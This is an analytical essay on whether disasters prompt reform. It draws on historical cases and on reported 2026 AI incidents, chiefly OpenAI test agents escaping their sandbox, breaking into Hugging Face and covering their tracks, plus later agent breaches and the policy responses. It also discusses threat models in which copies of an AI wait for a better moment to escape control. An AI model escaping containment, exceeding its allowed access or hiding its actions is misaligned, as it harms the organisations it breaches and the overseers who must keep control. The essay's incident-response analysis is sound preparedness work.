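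### How the cases and the statistics can both be right

Lists of famous disasters make reform look more common than it is, because people choose the disasters by their results. A historian who traces the origins of an important safety treaty will often find a disaster, but will never come across the many disasters that led to no reform. AI Impacts describes policy change as part of what makes an event worth including, so we would expect most of its entries to have clear consequences, and ten of the twelve did. Wilkinson and colleagues included Covid-19 as a cautionary tale, but their three cases are too few to show how often crises lead to reform.

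The statistics have the opposite weakness, because they can miss real reforms. The disaster database includes any event that killed ten people or affected a hundred, and few of those were nearly as severe as Chernobyl. The 85-country study does look for periods that were unusually bad for each country, but in a country with few disasters, even such a period may be too mild to change national policy.

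That study also has a timing problem, because the first set of ratings covers the same years as the disasters. If a country had a flood in 2008, raised its rating from 3 to 4 in its second report and then stayed there, its average for the first period would be 3.5, so the researchers would count an improvement of only 0.5. If the country had reformed before its first report, they would count no improvement.

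Some reforms take far longer than eight years. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970, and two years later the new country started a volunteer warning programme. Another cyclone still killed about 140,000 people in 1991. Bangladesh then built many more shelters, and a cyclone of similar strength in 2007 killed fewer than 5,000. A study that covered only the 1970s and 1980s might have classed the country's response as a failure to learn.

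A hypothetical example shows how the statistical and historical evidence can both be right. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 disasters, somebody has a workable remedy and an institution is able to adopt it, and that half of those disasters lead to reform. Of the other 900, only 2 per cent do. That makes 50 + 18 = 68 reforms, so about 7 per cent of disasters lead to reform, an effect small enough that a statistical study could easily miss it. But a historian who studied only the 68 reforms would find that a disaster led to every one, and that people had prepared for most of the reforms in advance.

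This explanation fits the Chernobyl conventions and the Financial Stability Board well, but it is hard to test because someone can find an earlier proposal for almost any reform and call it the groundwork. A fairer test would be to record which countries had remedies and institutions ready before a disaster, and then check whether those countries reformed more often. The finding that economic losses led to action only in cities in countries with stable, competent governments gives the explanation some support, but those countries are also richer, which could account for the result.

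### Preparing without a catastrophe

Governments have sometimes acted before a catastrophe. No asteroid has caused mass deaths in recorded history, but in 1980 a group led by the physicist Luis Alvarez proposed that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs. In 1992 a NASA working group published a plan to search for dangerous asteroids. Two years later, astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave marks as large as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years, and reached that target only slightly late.

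The search for smaller asteroids has gone more slowly. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of those more than 140 metres across by 2020, but astronomers had found well under half by then. An asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. Space agencies then formed an international warning network with the UN's support. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

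Asteroids were an easy case because astronomers could calculate the danger, the search was cheap, and they wanted to look at asteroids anyway. Nobody profits from an asteroid heading for the Earth, but AI companies and the governments that support them could gain a great deal from the technology that might cause a catastrophe, so they are more likely to resist safeguards.

The ozone treaty is a closer comparison in this respect, because it did restrict a profitable industry. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers fought the idea for years, but governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

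The discovery of the ozone hole made the danger vivid, and in September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of CFCs, though scientists hadn't yet proved that CFCs were causing the hole. By then DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits and was working on substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and let members tighten the limits as evidence improved, which they began to do in 1990. Countries have since ended nearly all production of the substances the protocol covers.

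The ozone hole and the comet that hit Jupiter were still focusing events of a kind, though they were observations rather than catastrophes. People could interpret them because scientists had spent years on the theory. A convincing demonstration of a dangerous AI ability might have a similar effect without killing anyone, if officials already knew what it meant and had responses to choose from.

### The limit of learning from disasters

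Nobody can learn from extinction, so people have to learn from smaller disasters, and they may draw the wrong lessons. In Britain in the 1990s, a brain disease spread from cattle to people through infected meat. AI Impacts reports that opposition to genetically modified food then grew sharply across Europe, although genetic modification had nothing to do with the disease. A minor AI disaster could likewise lead to rules that do little about a worse one.

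A simple calculation shows the gamble. Let q be the chance that any given AI disaster is one that nobody survives, and let r be the chance that people respond to a disaster they do survive by removing the danger. If disasters keep happening until one of these two things occurs, the chance that people remove the danger in time is:

P(in time) = (1 − q) × r / (q + (1 − q) × r)

If q is 10 per cent and r is 20 per cent, the chance of acting in time is about 64 per cent, so extinction comes first more than a third of the time. If preparation raised r to 50 per cent, the chance of acting in time would be about 82 per cent. These values are invented, and the formula assumes that disasters are independent and that one good response removes the danger permanently. The example still shows that waiting is risky even when most disasters would be survivable. Responding to later disasters cannot reduce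 the 10 per cent chance that the first one causes extinction.

The calculation doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, which might never include a sudden disaster that could open a policy window.

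## AI incidents in 2026 and plans made before a disaster

The events of 2026 are an early test of whether an AI warning shot leads people to prepare. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Over the next five months, companies paused some of their work, the White House announced new initiatives, and California sued OpenAI. It is much less clear that anyone is better prepared for a worse incident.

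### The breach and the warnings

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model drove most of the attack. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* summarises reports by METR and Redwood Research that about 700 agents took part and tried to cover their tracks while working to complete the test.

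Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). The company could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that for weeks before the breach, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments.

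On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It reported a fourth case in September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" at OpenAI, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). These totals can't show how much more dangerous one company's models are than the other's, because they depend on what each side counts as an incident.

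The public warnings in September went further than the incidents themselves. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable AI, said in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology "could cause human extinction", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Most headlines about Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent left out his view that current models pose little risk. As The State of AI points out, he was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. Jacob Coxon said that in the most aggressive scenarios, events could be out of control by the end of 2027. People can check whether that happens, but if it doesn't, his claim won't be refuted, because it was about what could happen.

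### What followed

| Date | Response | Binding? | Under way before the breach? | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 4 August | Open letter asking for control over the pace of AI development | No | Anthropic had called in June for an option to slow down or pause | An appeal to companies and governments |
| From 18 August | OpenAI and Anthropic announce pauses in some training and testing | No | As above | OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August and announced a new pause in September |
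| 25 September | US-China dialogue and channel for AI incidents | No | Scientists from both countries had held talks since 2023 | Announced, with another exchange due by November |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | No | Companies had made voluntary promises in 2023 | Signed |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force | Not on companies | Trump had an AI adviser from the start of his term | Leaders named, first report due about 1 February 2027 |
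| Late September to 16 November | Lawsuits against OpenAI and other developers | Only if a court grants an order | No | Filed |

None of these responses is a law, and some of the strongest measures came before the breach, so it can't have caused them. By mid-June the Illinois legislature had passed a bill requiring frontier developers to have outsiders audit their safety practices, the first such rule in the United States, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July, five days before the attack began. The federal government also ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's launch on 9 June, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted them, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

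The pauses are the clearest effect of the breach. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking skills and some of its riskier training. But six days after OpenAI resumed its largest run, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got round restrictions on internet access. The company then paused work on its most capable models more widely until it was confident in new safeguards, and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions had a real effect because they delayed products, but a company can end a voluntary pause when a rival gets ahead.

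The White House accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes it as a commitment by companies to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding". The agreements that let outside evaluators into Anthropic and OpenAI are more concrete, but they follow promises the companies' leaders made more than two weeks before the accord.

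Trump assigned the Super Intelligence Force to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. Its report is due within 120 days. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the force will also review how the government learns of breaches and recommend better responses under existing powers. That review could improve preparedness considerably if it leads to a duty to report incidents. Four days after Washington announced the incident channel with China, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI. The channel could still be useful, since two governments can warn each other of accidents without agreeing on regulation.

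The lawsuits are the only responses in the table that could force a company to change. In September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology asked a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It says the breach harmed it by diverting its staff to educating the public, a much less direct injury than Hugging Face suffered. OpenAI called the suit meritless. On 12 November, other non-profits sued five developers to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Four days later, California accused OpenAI of breaking state law by testing a dangerous product without adequate safeguards. OpenAI said California was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

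This record is thin, but five months is a short time. Governments adopted the Chernobyl conventions within five months of the accident, but the *Titanic* convention took 21 months. Political support for AI regulation may also be growing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in November that the midterm elections had favoured candidates who support it, though the center itself campaigns on AI risk.

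Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if people can't deny the problem, the harm falls equally on all the major powers, the field has trusted experts, and institutions for coordinating a response already exist. The breach met the third condition, since cybersecurity has trusted experts. But it was an attack by one American company's software on another company, so other governments had little reason to feel threatened, and no international body was responsible for dealing with it.

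### Whether warning shots unlock action

People who expect warning shots often reason that faulty AI will come before capable AI. An AI would have to be nearly flawless to defeat humanity, and *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024) argues that visible failures by faulty systems could be almost certain to come first. Suppose 20 AI systems would each like to escape human control, and each has a 10 per cent chance of trying too early and failing in public. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance of at least one public failure is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. But copies of the same model tend to make the same judgements, so 20 copies might all wait for a better moment, or act together, as hundreds did in July.

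Early writers on AI safety often assumed that AI would go from seeming fine to uncontrollable too quickly for any warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this now looks less likely, partly because AI systems are good at some tasks and poor at others. The July breach supports that view, but it doesn't show that people will use the warning well.

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the campaigner Holly Elmore criticises the hope that a small disaster will persuade everyone that safety advocates were right all along. She thinks this won't happen automatically, and she refuses to hope for disasters that she is trying to prevent. A reader discussing the piece suggested preparing instead for "windows of opportunity", when officials and the public are unusually attentive. This avoids wishing for harm and also covers events such as an election or a resignation like Coxon's.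 Both sides can agree that somebody has to prepare the proposal beforehand, but they differ over how much the event itself will help their cause.

People drew incompatible lessons from the July breach, which supports Elmore on one point. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said it proved what his company had "long believed", that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. Bonta blamed OpenAI's culture. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said the answer to AI's risks was for America to be first. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) dismissed many claims of imminent rogue-AI attacks as science-fiction anxieties, although agents had carried out such an attack less than three months earlier. A future attack could even increase spending on AI, since its victims would be the obvious customers for AI defences.

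Repeated incidents may also come to seem normal. OpenAI told California that every major laboratory has the same problem. That is a reason for concern about the whole industry, but it could also lead people to accept such breaches as a normal part of making AI. So far, repeated incidents seem to have had the opposite effect in Washington. AFP reported in Khaleej Times that attitudes to AI had soured there and that a run of incidents had added to lawmakers' fears.

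The next warning might come too late, or nobody might recognise it. One of the breach's investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the breach was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security, warns that investigators may not be able to tell whether AI was involved in a cyberattack or an outbreak; a virus, for example, doesn't carry a record of who or what helped to design it.

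Even a clear warning is hard to use if engineers can't explain it. After the Apollo 1 fire killed its crew, NASA's engineers identified the cause, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts this with AI, whose makers often can't explain unexpected behaviour. METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Lawmakers who act within a fortnight of an incident will probably not know its cause.

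### What people can settle in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, call preparing for a crisis a second-best approach. They would prefer governments to agree on rules now, but don't expect the United States and China to do so. Egan and colleagues focus on the American government and want it to manage AI risks without heavy regulation. Both reports came out before the July breach and recommend many of the same preparations.

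A plan first needs a definition of an AI incident. Egan and colleagues want one that covers attacks on AI systems, attacks carried out with AI, and AI failures or misuse that endanger infrastructure or national security. The July breach doesn't clearly fit this definition, because nobody used the agents as a weapon and a repository of AI models isn't obviously vital infrastructure. A revised definition should explicitly include cases where AI systems enter other people's computers without anyone telling them to.

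The plan also needs triggers, the conditions that bring special powers into force. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to specify these in advance so that officials don't spend the first day arguing about whether the situation is a crisis. They also want countries to agree on "red lines", such as AI helping to design a biological weapon. An official who saw evidence that a red line had been crossed would know which reports to make and which agencies to call.

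Somebody must then have the legal power to act. American law contains many emergency powers, but Egan and colleagues' account suggests that several would have been little use in July. A president who declares a national emergency can draw on more than 130 statutes, but the one presidents use most often requires a threat largely from abroad, which would rule out a failed test in California. In 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency ordered civilian government departments to disconnect a faulty product within two days, but it can't give such urgent orders to an AI developer.

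Egan and colleagues therefore recommend playbooks that list which powers apply to which events and whom officials must notify. Ordinary federal rules often take two or three years to make, whereas Congress passed its main Covid-19 relief package in little more than a week. Officials would have to keep the playbooks current, unlike the national plan for responding to cyberattacks, which was first published in 2016 and went eight years without a substantial revision.

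International agreements take longer, so having a draft ready is especially valuable. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol that limits hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. An American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest settling an agreement's scope, main duties and enforcement methods in advance, and writing the rest as separate modules for different kinds of crisis.

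Wilkinson and colleagues would give AI safety and security institutes a formal role in crisis response, and would let the international network of institutes host rapid-response teams from allied countries. This would change the institutes' work a good deal. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours. Egan and colleagues propose 100 staff for the American center and a budget of $59.2 million a year, about six times what Congress allowed its predecessor in 2024. Companies might also show less to an institute that can shut down their systems. An institute could avoid this by giving technical advice and leaving shutdown decisions to a minister or regulator.

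Governments also need ways to reach companies and each other. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after slow messages made war more likely during the Cuban missile crisis. Egan and colleagues propose talks with China on incident response that would include officials, academics and companies. Participants could work out the technical details of the new incident channel, such as what a warning should contain and who has to answer it at night.

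Rehearsals show whether the contacts work. The US cybersecurity agency held two AI exercises in 2024, and OpenAI took part in the first, along with Microsoft, the FBI and observers from four allied countries. In 2026, OpenAI needed a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to trace it to its own agents. If participants are told at the start which AI system is responsible, an exercise doesn't test tracing, which turned out to be one of the hardest steps.

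The last preparation is to set up a body that would investigate a disaster. The United States had one for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board. In 2024 it found that Chinese hackers had got into American officials' email because of avoidable mistakes at Microsoft, which had publicly given the wrong cause. But the board had part-time members, couldn't compel companies to give evidence, and completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues want an AI board with full-time members and the power to demand evidence.

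### A hypothetical incident, hour by hour

Suppose a country has adopted such a plan. Its law requires companies to report any automated intrusion into another organisation's systems within an hour of discovering it. If the intrusion disrupts an essential service, or nobody can confirm that it has stopped, a named minister may order a company to suspend specific AI systems for up to 72 hours. If the minister doesn't answer the phone within 15 minutes, a deputy decides.

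At 2 a.m. an engineer at a company that runs hospital booking systems sees unknown programs copying passwords. She closes the accounts they are using and calls the national AI institute. The institute's duty officer doesn't know whether AI is involved but can open an incident, because the law's conditions depend on what the intruder does, not who or what it is.

By 3 a.m. the engineer has traced the programs to a cloud provider, which identifies its customer as an AI developer. The developer's night manager discovers that agents in an overnight test have reached the internet. He stops the test and reports it.

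At 4 a.m., booking systems fail in 40 hospitals. Before the test ended, the agents had copied programs onto the booking company's machines, and the developer doesn't know how many. The duty officer calls the minister, who signs an order that government lawyers drafted a year earlier. It requires the developer to keep all its records and stop every agent based on the same model from using outside systems. Customers can still use the model to answer questions. The hospitals switch to the appointment lists they print each evening.

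At 6 a.m. the engineers find that the agents also reached computers in France and China. The duty officer sends both governments the addresses and file names that would let them find the programs. The officer contacts China through the incident channel and explains that the intrusion came from a failed test. Chinese officials may doubt this, but they can check the details, and an early warning makes the intrusion look less like an attack.

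By noon a joint team from the institute, the developer and the booking company has removed the programs it can find. The government publishes what it knows and says it hasn't established the cause. At 2 a.m. the next day, after eight hours without new activity, the minister narrows the order to the version of the model used in the test. A judge reviews the order within 48 hours, and it expires after 72 hours. The investigation board takes over the records and promises a short factual account within two weeks.

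The 3 a.m. step is the most doubtful, given how long OpenAI took in July. If the developer remained unknown for a week, the minister would have nobody to give the order to. The plan therefore needs a second order, also drafted in advance, telling cloud and hosting companies to cut off the intruder's accounts. Only this order would be useful if the agents ran on a model that anyone could download, because no single developer could switch it off. A rehearsal should test both orders, preferably at night and without warning the minister.

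### When a plan could do harm

A government could use emergency powers against a company because it disliked the owner's politics, or keep them long after the danger had passed. A national emergency that the United States declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 40 years later. Egan and colleagues also note that critics accuse federal agencies of using a fast procedure for urgent rules to push through controversial ones. Even a well-meant order can do harm if it shuts down a system that hospitals or banks depend on.

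Wilkinson and colleagues want crisis powers to come with public scrutiny, strict transparency and limits set by courts. In the hypothetical plan, the order covers only specific systems, expires after three days and goes before a judge. The minister should also have to publish the reasons for it, because otherwise outsiders can't tell caution from favouritism. Abuse is also possible without a plan, since a frightened government will look for the broadest power it already has. A narrow power that legislators debated calmly is probably safer, provided they don't let ministers renew it indefinitely.

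A plan made in advance may also not suit the disaster that happens. Suspending a model wouldn't stop an outbreak if the model had already helped someone make the pathogen, and the health ministry would have to take charge instead of the AI institute. Wilkinson and colleagues' modules would help here, because the contact lists, record-keeping duties and arrangements for informing the public would stay the same, while the orders would differ. Gradual disempowerment may not begin with an emergency, so a government could instead schedule a yearly review of which decisions it has handed to AI systems and whether people could still take them back.

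A poor plan is more dangerous when it is written in advance, because frightened officials tend to adopt whatever is ready. If AI companies wrote most of the plan, it might protect them from liability or burden smaller rivals. If an institute wrote it with only rogue AI agents in mind, officials might mistake an ordinary criminal attack for the work of rogue agents. Legislators could require every exercise that tests the plan to include incidents designed by people who had no part in writing it, with at least one in which the right decision is not to use the emergency powers.
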